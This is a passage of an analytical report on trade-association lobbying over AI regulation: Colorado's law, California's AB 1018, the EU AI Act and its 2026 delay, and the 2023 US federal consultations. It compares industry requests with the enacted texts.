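The Chamber also wanted companies to disclose categories of data sources, such as "public records", instead of naming each source. Naming every source is hard for a company that buys data through several intermediaries, but an applicant whose file contains somebody else's criminal conviction needs to know which database it came from. The Chamber's fallback, naming only the source that supplied the deployer directly, seems a workable compromise.

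Other business groups made similar complaints about timing and conflicts with existing law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In joint comments on the same draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the rules a positive step but argued that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility.

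As of late 2026, Colorado's 2024 law has been repealed and its replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As of May, xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### California's AB 1018

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried three times to pass a similar law in California. Her first bill, AB 331 in 2023, would have allowed individuals to sue. AB 2930 followed in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025. AB 1018's outside sponsors were the service workers' union SEIU California and TechEquity Action, according to California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025). The bill covered decisions on jobs, housing, education, credit and much else. CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows that early drafts required developers to evaluate performance and deployers to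 submit their systems to outside audits. The drafts also gave people notice, an opt-out and an appeal. Public authorities, not individuals, would have brought the lawsuits.

California's Assembly passed AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems, by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025. On 13 August a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's largest business lobby, set out its objections in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a letter that is also on TechNet's website. Legislators had already removed the opt-out and most of the audit duties for deployers. The coalition asked them to remove the remaining audit requirements too, arguing that a third-party AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and that companies were "fully capable of self-assessments". It also wanted them to remove the notices and the rights to correct and appeal, exempt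 businesses with 100 employees or fewer, and let only the attorney general enforce the law.

Some of the letter's criticisms were sound. The bill applied to software that "assists" human decisions, and the coalition argued that this could include the calendar an employer checks before offering an interview. It also objected to a new statutory definition of disparate impact. Under California's main law on discrimination by businesses, claimants usually have to prove intent, so an assessment could find disparate impact where no court would find discrimination.

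The coalition's argument that auditors hardly exist was weaker. Companies will not pay for audits that nobody requires, so the shortage would probably continue until a law created demand. The bill also delayed the audit requirement for five years. The coalition replied that this merely postponed the problem, but did not explain why an auditing industry couldn't grow in that time.

In September 2025 Bauer-Kahan held the bill over to the next year for more talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents (CalMatters, 2025). When it came back in August 2026 it was much narrower. It no longer required outside audits or impact assessments, and its disclosure and appeal provisions applied only after an adverse outcome, a term it defined in almost exactly the words of Colorado's new law. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the Orange County Business Council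 acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed because the bill still created a new compliance and liability regime.

In 2025 the coalition told legislators that self-assessment was an adequate substitute for outside audits. A year later the bill required neither, but at least one business group still opposed it, so audits can't have been that group's decisive objection.

The bill reached the stage for a final Senate vote on 30 August 2026. The legislature was due to adjourn the next day, according to CalMatters' *Keep an eye on these 5 deals* (2026). No vote or later step is recorded, so the bill probably died when the session ended.

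California did enact a narrower rule on the same subject when Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act" (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group). Under the bill that legislators passed, employers can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and if they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

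The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. That is close to the limit the coalition had sought for AB 1018. However, the regulations also require businesses to give a more detailed notice than Colorado's and, in many cases, to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal.

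### Why BSA differed from the other associations

The associations' memberships explain much of this. BSA's members sell software to other companies, which want to know whether a hiring tool will get them sued. A law that specifies what each party must document lets those customers know in advance, and it limits developers' responsibility to what they can control. Impact assessments cost little for a large software company that already does them but may be harder for small competitors, though BSA does not give this as a reason for its position.

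General business groups mostly represent deployers. The California coalition spoke for staffing agencies that search through thousands of CVs and would have to notify people who had never applied. The US Chamber's complaints in Colorado nearly all concern what deployers must disclose, trace and review. Clearly dividing duties between developers and deployers doesn't help these companies much if the deployers' duties are the more expensive ones.

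Consumer platforms often build AI tools and use them on their own customers, so a law that divides duties between developers and deployers would give them both sets of duties. Virginia's HB 2094 divided duties this way and required impact assessments, much as BSA had recommended. In 2025 NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked the governor to veto the bill, and he did.

The explanation has limits, partly because BSA and the California coalition both opposed compulsory outside audits, so they were closer on that point than their general positions suggest. Associations also share members. Microsoft could support mandatory assessments through BSA while other groups it funds opposed them, and outsiders couldn't tell which position it cared about more.

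### Did industry drafts weaken the bills?

Civil-rights groups often say that industry rewrote these laws. The best evidence is a March 2024 report by the news site The Record that bills in several states shared language promoted by Workday, a BSA member. Critics particularly objected to definitions that covered only tools that were a "controlling factor" in a decision, a phrase used in AB 331, because an employer could avoid the law by saying that a human made the final decision.

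The texts allow a more direct test. The table shows what became of the four protections that civil-rights groups wanted.

| Law or bill | Independent audit | Notice | Human appeal | New right for individuals to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colorado SB 24-205, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes, if technically feasible | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, if commercially reasonable | No |
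| California AB 1018, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| California AB 1018, August 2026 | No | After an adverse outcome | After an adverse outcome | No |

The claim holds up for audits and lawsuits. None of these texts gave individuals a new right to sue, and California dropped its audit requirement after business groups asked for its removal. The claim holds up less well for notice and appeal, which the California coalition wanted deleted but which survived in reduced form. The definitions also became broader in one respect, because AB 1018 covered software that merely assists a decision, while AB 331 had required the software to be a controlling factor.

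It is harder to say whether the associations caused the changes. In California, the bill's author needed votes and the governor's signature, and the changes closely followed the lobbying. In Colorado, there was also a court order, a reluctant governor and federal pressure, any of which might have been enough to cause the changes. Business software companies did not get the law they had asked for either. Their association, BSA, had told Congress to require annual impact assessments, but Colorado's final law and California's final draft both left out this requirement, making the legislation weaker than BSA's own proposal.

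### Where the AI labs were

The companies that train the most capable models took little visible part in this argument, with the clear exception of xAI, which went to court. None appears among the speakers at the Colorado hearing in May 2026, although some may have sent written testimony. Workday and the staffing agencies had more at stake. BSA settled its position on impact assessments before OpenAI joined, so that position is not evidence of what OpenAI wanted. Trade associations represented Google and Meta, and both companies also run their own advertising and hiring systems, so their interests are not only those of AI labs.

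One possible reason for the quiet is in the text of Colorado's new law. A general chatbot falls outside the definition of automated decision-making technology if nobody sells, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. A recruiter who pastes 300 CVs into such a chatbot and asks for the best 105 intends that use, so the employer would probably owe the applicants notice and an explanation, while the lab that trained the model would probably owe them nothing.

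## The EU AI Act, from consultation to delay

The European Union's AI Act treats that recruiter differently. An employer who turns a general chatbot into a CV-screening tool can take on the legal duties of the tool's maker, and the lab that trained the model has its own duties regardless of how the employer uses the model. Trade associations had opposed such duties for labs since 2022. They failed to keep them out of the law, but they got much of what they wanted elsewhere in it, and in 2026 they got a delay.

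An EU law starts as a draft from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament, whose elected members are called MEPs, and the Council, which represents national governments, each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from the three institutions then settle the text in closed meetings called trilogues. This process took from April 2021 to December 2023 for the AI Act. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other uses have no new rules.

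### The expert group and the 2020 white paper

In June 2018 the Commission set up a group of 52 experts to advise it on AI. DigitalEurope, Google and IBM had seats. Nearly half of the experts were business representatives, according to *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels. Nine of the academics and civil-society members had funding ties to large technology companies. Two of the academics, Andrea Renda and Luciano Floridi, said they saw no conflict between their Google ties and their role in the group.

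The group's 2019 ethics guidelines were voluntary, like ITI's 2017 principles. Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor in the group, complained that non-negotiable "red lines" had disappeared from the text and called the exercise "ethics-washing".

The Commission went further in a white paper of February 2020, which proposed binding rules for high-risk AI. An application would count as high-risk if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare, and in a way likely to cause significant harm. A few uses, including recruitment, would always count. Companies might need to have such systems inspected or certified before selling them.

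DigitalEurope (2020) accepted new rules if they were narrow, although it saw "little to no gaps" in existing safety and liability law. It wanted officials to judge each use instead of each sector, and to consider how likely a harm was as well as how severe. ITI similarly asked that the definition of high risk consider the "probability and irreversibility of harm" in the worst case (quoted by Stolton in the European Business Review).

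The trade associations worried most about inspection before sale. DigitalEurope wanted any new checks to rely on self-assessment and to cover only the most dangerous cases. CCIA (2020) said companies should test their own high-risk systems against EU requirements, and that authorities should intervene afterwards "when required and in limited circumstances". In September CCIA (2020) also asked for a "clear and narrow" definition of high risk and warned that slow approvals could drive European startups to launch elsewhere.

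The Commission's proposal of April 2021 replaced the sector test with a list of specific uses and let most providers of listed systems assess their own compliance. Both changes match what the associations had asked for. But the Commission was copying the self-assessment model already used in most EU product law, so it might have made the same changes without the associations.

### The definition of AI

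The 2021 proposal defined AI by listing techniques, including machine learning, statistical approaches and "search and optimisation methods". DigitalEurope (2021) called the definition "too wide" because it covered ordinary software. A delivery company's route planner, which searches for the cheapest path between addresses, would have counted as AI. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called the definition "too broad" in its paper *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021). DOT Europe (2021), which represents internet companies, wanted to exclude purely statistical and linear programming systems.

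Calling the route planner AI would have made little difference to its owner, because planning deliveries is not a high-risk use. The definition matters more for a bank that scores loan applicants with a simple statistical formula. The formula was plainly AI under the 2021 wording, but a narrower definition lets the bank's lawyers argue that it isn't, while the rejected applicant is no better off. Joanna Bryson, a professor whom Schyns quoted, objected to the Council's narrower draft on these grounds.

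The final Act dropped the list. It covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. DigitalEurope had recommended a similar definition in 2020, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The associations got the change they wanted, but the US government had also complained to the Council about an "over-inclusive" definition, and many national governments agreed.

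### The high-risk list

In 2021 DigitalEurope wrote of the Act's list of high-risk uses, "We support having such a detailed list", and asked only for more precision. Its example of an imprecise entry was "management and operation of critical infrastructure", which might cover a power company's office software. By 2023 it wanted a way to exempt individual systems from the list.

Parliament and the Council had each proposed an exemption from the high-risk category. The Council would have excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have excluded systems that posed no significant risk, but providers would have had to notify the authorities, who would have had three months to object. DigitalEurope's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) asked negotiators to treat a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm and also made decisions itself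 or materially influenced them. It also opposed notification, arguing that if one AI system in ten was high-risk, as the Commission had assumed, authorities might receive hundreds of notices a month, and some would object just to gain time. DigitalEurope proposed instead that providers write down their reasoning and show it to authorities on request. Microsoft asked for much the same thing.

More than a hundred civil-society organisations objected that this gave a company "the power to unilaterally decide whether or not it should apply to them", as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reported. Parliament's legal service also criticised the idea because it gave producers wide discretion to decide whether their systems were high-risk.

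The final Act follows DigitalEurope's proposal closely. A provider can exempt a listed system that, for instance, performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons and provide them on request. Legislators added a requirement that providers register exempted systems in an EU database and a ban on exempting any system that profiles people. The CV-scoring software from the warehouse example profiles applicants, so its maker could not use the exemption.

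### Duties along the supply chain

The Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. DigitalEurope argued in its 2021 paper that many of these duties made sense only for the customer, who controls how the system is used and often retrains it on new data. It wanted companies to be free to divide the duties by contract.

The proposed AI Act required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard DigitalEurope called almost impossible to meet. Nobody can certify that a million CVs contain no errors, and developers sometimes deliberately train on flawed data so that a system can handle it. The final text requires data to be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

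The request for freedom of contract mostly failed. Legislators kept the provider's duties in the statute and let companies reallocate them by contract mainly when one sells another's system under its own name. A customer becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, so a recruiter that repurposes a chatbot in this way takes on the maker's duties. DigitalEurope supported that rule, which suits companies that sell general tools.

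Parliament also wanted customers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. DigitalEurope called this "merely duplicative" of the assessments that EU privacy law requires, and asked that companies at least be allowed to combine the two. The final Act requires the assessment only from public bodies, private companies providing public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so an ordinary warehouse employer is exempt. Those who must do the assessment can build on their privacy assessment.

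### General-purpose AI in 2022

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies build it into their products. The 2021 proposal did not cover such models specifically. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission thought specific coverage was unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". In 2022 France, which was chairing the Council, proposed requirements for general-purpose systems that were lighter than those for high-risk ones. Providers would check their own compliance.

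Google lobbied against this separately from its associations. Marian Croak, a vice-president, argued at a conference in April 2022 that a company adapting a model to a task should be responsible for complying, not the company that made the model. In July Google wrote to the Commission that rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. Microsoft wrote that it saw "no need" for a section on such systems.

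BSA asked for the most, promoting a letter in September 2022 that urged EU institutions to "reject the recent proposals on General Purpose AI". The stated grounds were that companies used such systems mainly for low-risk tasks and that the rules would deter development in Europe, including by small firms. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, advised its members not to sign, and its secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti, saw no benefit for them.

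A ten-person company might build a hiring assistant on a lab's model. The lab doesn't know its model will be used for hiring, so it can't test for bias in that use. The company knows the use but has never seen the training data, so it can't document or fix the data. If the law applies only to the finished product, the company is responsible for both the bias testing and the data. BSA was right that a model's maker can't assess every possible use, but leaving the maker out of the law would not have helped small companies like this one.

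Allied for Startups signed BSA's letter. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but it says they have no vote and that it consults its member associations when forming positions. It also said the proposed duties would cover many European startups. They would cover startups that train models, but far more startups build on models trained by others.

In December 2022 the Council left the details to a Commission measure at least a year and a half away, although BSA had asked for rejection.

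### ChatGPT and the fight over foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Council adopted its position, and the release made postponement harder to defend. In March 2023 the two MEPs leading Parliament's work proposed classifying systems as high-risk if they write complex text without human oversight. MEPs recorded 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month in 2023 that Corporate Europe Observatory examined.

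OpenAI was new to Brussels and had seven recorded meetings with MEPs in 2023. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP who met the company, recalled that it demonstrated ChatGPT, said it was doing all it could to keep AI safe, and called for "flexibility". In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened that the company would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat.

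Associations that had criticised the Commission's 2021 draft later defended it, because Parliament's alternative was stricter. Fourteen industry groups, including BSA and the carmakers' association ACEA, urged Parliament not to deviate "significantly" from the original, according to Agence Europe.

Parliament's position of June 2023 dropped the idea that text generators were high-risk by default. It put separate duties on the makers of "foundation models", its term for the large models underneath products like ChatGPT. These makers would have to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks, and makers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, thought this covered too little.

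The companies then sent governments their own amendments. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed disclosing copyrighted training data, and Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. Meta sent national governments a 134-page table that set its preferred wording beside the three institutions' drafts.

In October 2023 negotiators considered stricter rules for only the most capable models. Microsoft supported concentrating on "the most capable category of models", but Google wanted negotiators to reject the special tier, which it compared to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. Both companies belonged to DigitalEurope, which took no side on the tier in its paper that month. It asked for a "light-touch approach" centred on sharing information with customers, and said any requirements on foundation models should be "high-level, indicative". That wording was vague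 enough for both companies to accept, though this may not be why DigitalEurope chose it.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the December deal

European companies also opposed the model rules. Some 150 of them signed an open letter claiming that Parliament's draft would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty", as Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and adviser to Mistral AI, a Paris startup that had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, helped initiate the letter. He wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Aleph Alpha, Mistral's nearest German equivalent, also opposed binding rules on models.

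The argument from Mistral's supporters was better than Google's in one respect. Testing and documenting a model costs roughly the same whether its maker has 18 employees or 180,000, so fixed duties burden a small developer more. That supports exempting small models, but they used it to oppose rules for any model.

On 10 November France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models, and the talks stalled, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The three governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*.

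DigitalEurope took up the governments' plan within two weeks. Its *Joint statement* (2023) pointed out that only 8% of European companies used AI. Thirty-two national and European associations signed with DigitalEurope, and they backed limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency, according to the news report *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against overregulating AI foundation models*. They wrote that legislators should not "regulate them out of existence". Four days later BSA published a *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), in which several associations complained of "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions". The associations' demand had moved since 2022, when BSA asked for no rules on general-purpose AI at all. By November 2023 DigitalEurope was willing to accept transparency rules.

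Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that included separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. At the time, probably only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models had passed that threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

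The table compares what industry requested with the text that entered into force on 1 August 2024.

| Request | Who asked | Act as passed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of AI | DigitalEurope, BusinessEurope, DOT Europe | Granted |
| Providers document for themselves why a listed system is not high-risk | DigitalEurope, Microsoft | Granted, with registration and no exemption for profiling |
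| No fundamental-rights assessment by deployers | DigitalEurope | Kept for public services, credit scoring and some insurance |
| No rules on general-purpose AI | BSA | Refused |
| Only transparency rules for models | DigitalEurope | Granted for most models, refused for those with systemic risk |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training data | DigitalEurope, Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused; providers publish a summary |
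| No compulsory outside experts for models | Microsoft | Granted |
| At least 48 months to comply | DigitalEurope | 24 months for most high-risk systems, 12 for models |

### Who got the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that results like these came from privileged access. Its evidence includes counts of the meetings that officials declared.

| Meetings on AI | Total | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
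|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% | 13% |
| MEPs, 2023 to 12 October | 277 | 67% | About 10% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 87% | 12% |

The researchers used a tool called Parltrack to collect every meeting MEPs had declared, tens of thousands in all, and picked out those whose title or related file mentioned AI. They then sorted the lobbyists into categories using public information. Schyns acknowledges that only the MEPs leading work on a law have to declare meetings, and that some did so only after the researchers contacted them. Members of one right-wing group declared none. Neither assistants, who do much of the drafting, nor Council diplomats have to declare meetings.

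Because of these gaps, the totals are too low, and the percentages could be wrong in either direction. The number of meetings is also a poor measure of influence. Companies outnumber campaign groups, and the law would regulate them, so officials would hear from them more often even in a fair process. Not all the industry meetings were with American technology companies. Siemens had 12 with MEPs by January 2023, more than Meta. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had 18, second only to Google's 28.

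The documents that the group obtained through freedom-of-information requests are better evidence, because a reader can compare a lobbying request with the law. They also show that Microsoft sent governments a paper responding to the stricter tier for top models on 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported the tier, so somebody was keeping Microsoft informed. The group's claim that lobbying gutted the law is weaker. It published *Byte by byte* before the December deal, when it feared that negotiators might scrap the model rules, but the rules survived.

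Industry groups reply that officials need their expertise. In October 2023, DigitalEurope asked for "deeper consultation with industry experts" who could explain how complex rules would affect businesses. Such advice can improve a law, as the industry's point about error-free data shows. But companies that can pay for a 134-page table of amendments will supply more of it than a small campaign group can. Google and Meta did not answer the campaign group's questions for the February 2023 report, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" them.

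Corporate Europe Observatory put the tech sector's EU lobbying budget at €113 million in 2023, up from €97 million in 2021. LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026) gives €73 million a year, but counts only the biggest companies and associations, so the difference does not show that spending fell.

### The code of practice

The Act describes model providers' duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to show this some other way.

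The Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting of the EU's AI code, and more than 1,000 people took part. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. But Meta was unhappy with the second draft, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the company called it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper in early 2025.

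The experts delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the model duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and in many cases it commits their makers to using independent outside evaluators. Microsoft signed the code, although it had lobbied against including outside experts in the Act.

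CCIA Europe said the finished code still put a disproportionate burden on model providers, but its members disagreed on whether to sign it. Google and Amazon signed, although Google said it worried that the Act and the code would slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, arguing that the code went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

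The labs' signatures on the code are weak evidence that they liked the rules, because the duties were about to apply to every provider and the code was the easiest way to prove compliance. A week before the code came out, Mistral's chief executive signed a letter asking the Commission to postpone those duties for two years. Companies seem to have preferred a delay, with the code as their second choice.

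### The campaign to stop the clock

Companies can meet the Act's high-risk duties most easily by following technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were to write. DigitalEurope warned in 2021 that two years would not be enough to write them. Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that by mid-2025 the standards were late and some countries had not yet chosen a regulator.

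An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominated the standards work because few campaign groups could spare the hours. Companies may therefore share the blame for the delay they later cited, but this one account of who sat on the committees doesn't show that anyone slowed the work.

Poland, which was chairing the Council, proposed a "stop-the-clock" mechanism in June 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce backed it the same day in a post by Helzer and Torres (2025), who called the Act "not ready". On 26 June, in CCIA's *AI Act* (2025), CCIA Europe asked EU leaders for a pause "as long as necessary standards remain unavailable or delayed", and particularly emphasised the model rules due in August. In early July, 49 European business leaders asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk and the model duties, according to Quinn's *Tech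 Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*. Out-Law News published extracts from their letter.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause or grace period on 4 July 2025. "There is no stop the clock", he said, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The model duties began as planned on 2 August. On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

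The amendment's first version tied the new start date for high-risk duties to the readiness of standards, much as CCIA Europe had suggested, with final deadlines in case the standards were never ready. Parliament and the Council turned those deadlines into fixed dates. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun.

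| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the list, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
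| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

In October 2023, DigitalEurope asked for at least 48 months to comply. After the delay, companies that put AI inside regulated products have exactly 48 months from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and those with listed high-risk systems have 40. The business leaders wanted two more years and got 16 months for listed systems and 12 for products. Neither they nor CCIA Europe got any delay for models.

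Legislators also added bans that no association in this account had asked for. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the whole package to large technology companies, helped by the Trump administration, in an analysis reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026). That explanation is too simple for the AI Act. Postponing the duties on AI models would have helped the American labs most, but those duties were not postponed. The delay mainly helps companies that make or use hiring software, credit models, medical devices and machinery. Many of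 these companies are European, and a European government formally proposed the delay. American associations also asked for it, but the late standards gave the Commission a reason it could defend in public.

Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, writes that industry thinks the wider package moves too slowly and digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only gained time, since the changes are "more cosmetic than real". If so, the associations have a reason to ask for substantive cuts before December 2027.

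Only part of the Act therefore applies in December 2026. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on model providers since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company selling CV-scoring software to European warehouses has until 2 December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties, eleven months after Colorado's much lighter law is due to apply.

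## The White House commitments and federal consultations of 2023

In May 2023, when ChatGPT was less than six months old, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to regulate companies like his. The same month, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU. Until then, most American bills on AI had dealt with software that scores people, such as hiring tools. Senators now wanted to know what to do about the general models behind chatbots, and OpenAI proposed something the trade associations had not asked for.

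### The licensing proposal

In testimony on 16 May, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Labs would need a licence from the government. He also said that independent audits of models were very important.

Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other company witness, disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than "the technology itself", and to require impact assessments for the riskier uses. BSA, of which IBM was a member, held the same position. The third witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release, in something like a clinical trial. He said the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us".

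Four senators from both parties, Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker, supported a new federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The associations were much less keen. NetChoice's president, Steve DelBianco, warned against "bureaucratic reviews and approvals for every version of AI" in *Altman Should Encourage Innovation in AI, Not Wrap It in Red Tape*, a statement issued on the day of the hearing. Altman's proposed licence would have applied only above a threshold, so DelBianco was criticising a broader scheme than Altman's.

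Four weeks later SIIA (2023) told the Commerce Department that one-size-fits-all mandates, including external audits and "government pre-market approval", would hold back useful AI. In the same filing, it praised the Food and Drug Administration, which must authorise AI medical devices before anyone can sell them, for perhaps the most robust oversight of high-risk AI so far. SIIA evidently objected to prior approval as a general rule but accepted it for a product with a known medical use.

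The other associations' views have to be inferred from what they said about regulation in general:

- ITI's policy chief testified in September that new legislation made sense only for a specific harm that existing law could not handle (Strayer (2023), in *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*). A licence for every model above a threshold would fail that test, because it applies before anyone has identified a harm.
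- CCIA had told the EU in 2020 that companies should test their own high-risk systems and that authorities should step in afterwards. That rules out most licensing, but it predates Altman's proposal.
- TechNet (2023) opposed "overly prescriptive requirements" and the six-month pause in training the most powerful models that the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, had demanded in March. TechNet said a pause would only help foreign competitors.
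- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wanted the government to rely on existing laws and voluntary frameworks.
- BSA's *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* asked for a federal law, but one on high-risk uses.

The big AI companies did not agree on licensing either. Microsoft endorsed it later in May, although its association, BSA, did not ask for it. Google preferred to leave regulation to existing agencies, with technical advice from NIST, the federal standards agency.

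### The accountability consultation

Most of those filings responded to 34 questions published in April 2023 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on technology policy. The questions were about how audits, assessments and certifications could show that AI systems are trustworthy. NTIA's resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), counts more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from institutions. Industry, including trade associations, sent 48% of the institutional comments, advocacy groups 37% and research organisations 15%. Civil society had a much larger share of these comments than of the Brussels meetings, probably because anyone can send a comment, but an official has to agree to a meeting.

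Four associations answered the main questions as follows.

| Association | Compulsory outside audits | Certification or assessment | Disclosure | Who should oversee AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIIA | Against a general mandate; agencies could add audits for high-risk systems | Self-assessment for most systems | Where appropriate, with trade secrets protected | Existing agencies, with a White House office coordinating |
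| TechNet | "Premature" | Internal audits and industry codes | Signals to users that a system is trustworthy | Existing laws, with advice from sector experts |
| BSA | Against, because auditing is immature | Compulsory impact assessments, which companies certify themselves | Assessments stay confidential, but regulators can ask for them | Existing agencies first, plus a federal law on high-risk uses |
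| US Chamber | "Strong apprehensions" | Developers of higher-risk AI could state the standards they follow | Plain-language summaries of data, purpose and safeguards | Existing agencies and laws |

None of the four asked for a new regulator. TechNet complained that there was no established system of credentials for AI auditors, and the US Chamber said the field still needed more research and standardisation. BSA repeated the objection it had made to New York City, that auditing lacked agreed standards and professional oversight, and added that a company could therefore choose the auditor with the most favourable criteria. BSA's point about choosing auditors is a good objection to a badly designed audit law, but it is also a reason for the government to set the criteria. The US Chamber said audits could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that developers would pass the cost on to their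 customers.

BSA wanted to keep impact assessments private, arguing that staff would look less hard for problems if they expected publication. Under its scheme, the employer in the warehouse example would certify that it had assessed its hiring software, and a regulator could read the assessment during an investigation. The women the software rejected would not see the ratio of 0.625. BSA also criticised New York City's rule that employers must post such figures, saying they might discourage people from applying to companies with low selection rates, making workforces less diverse. That could happen, but embarrassment over the figures might also push an employer to fix the tool.

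The US Chamber differed from the other associations on one point. It said developers should not be able to shift the whole burden onto deployers that use a system as instructed, and that the law should require developers to supply detailed instructions, including how to test for bias. The Chamber probably took this position because most of its members buy AI rather than build it.

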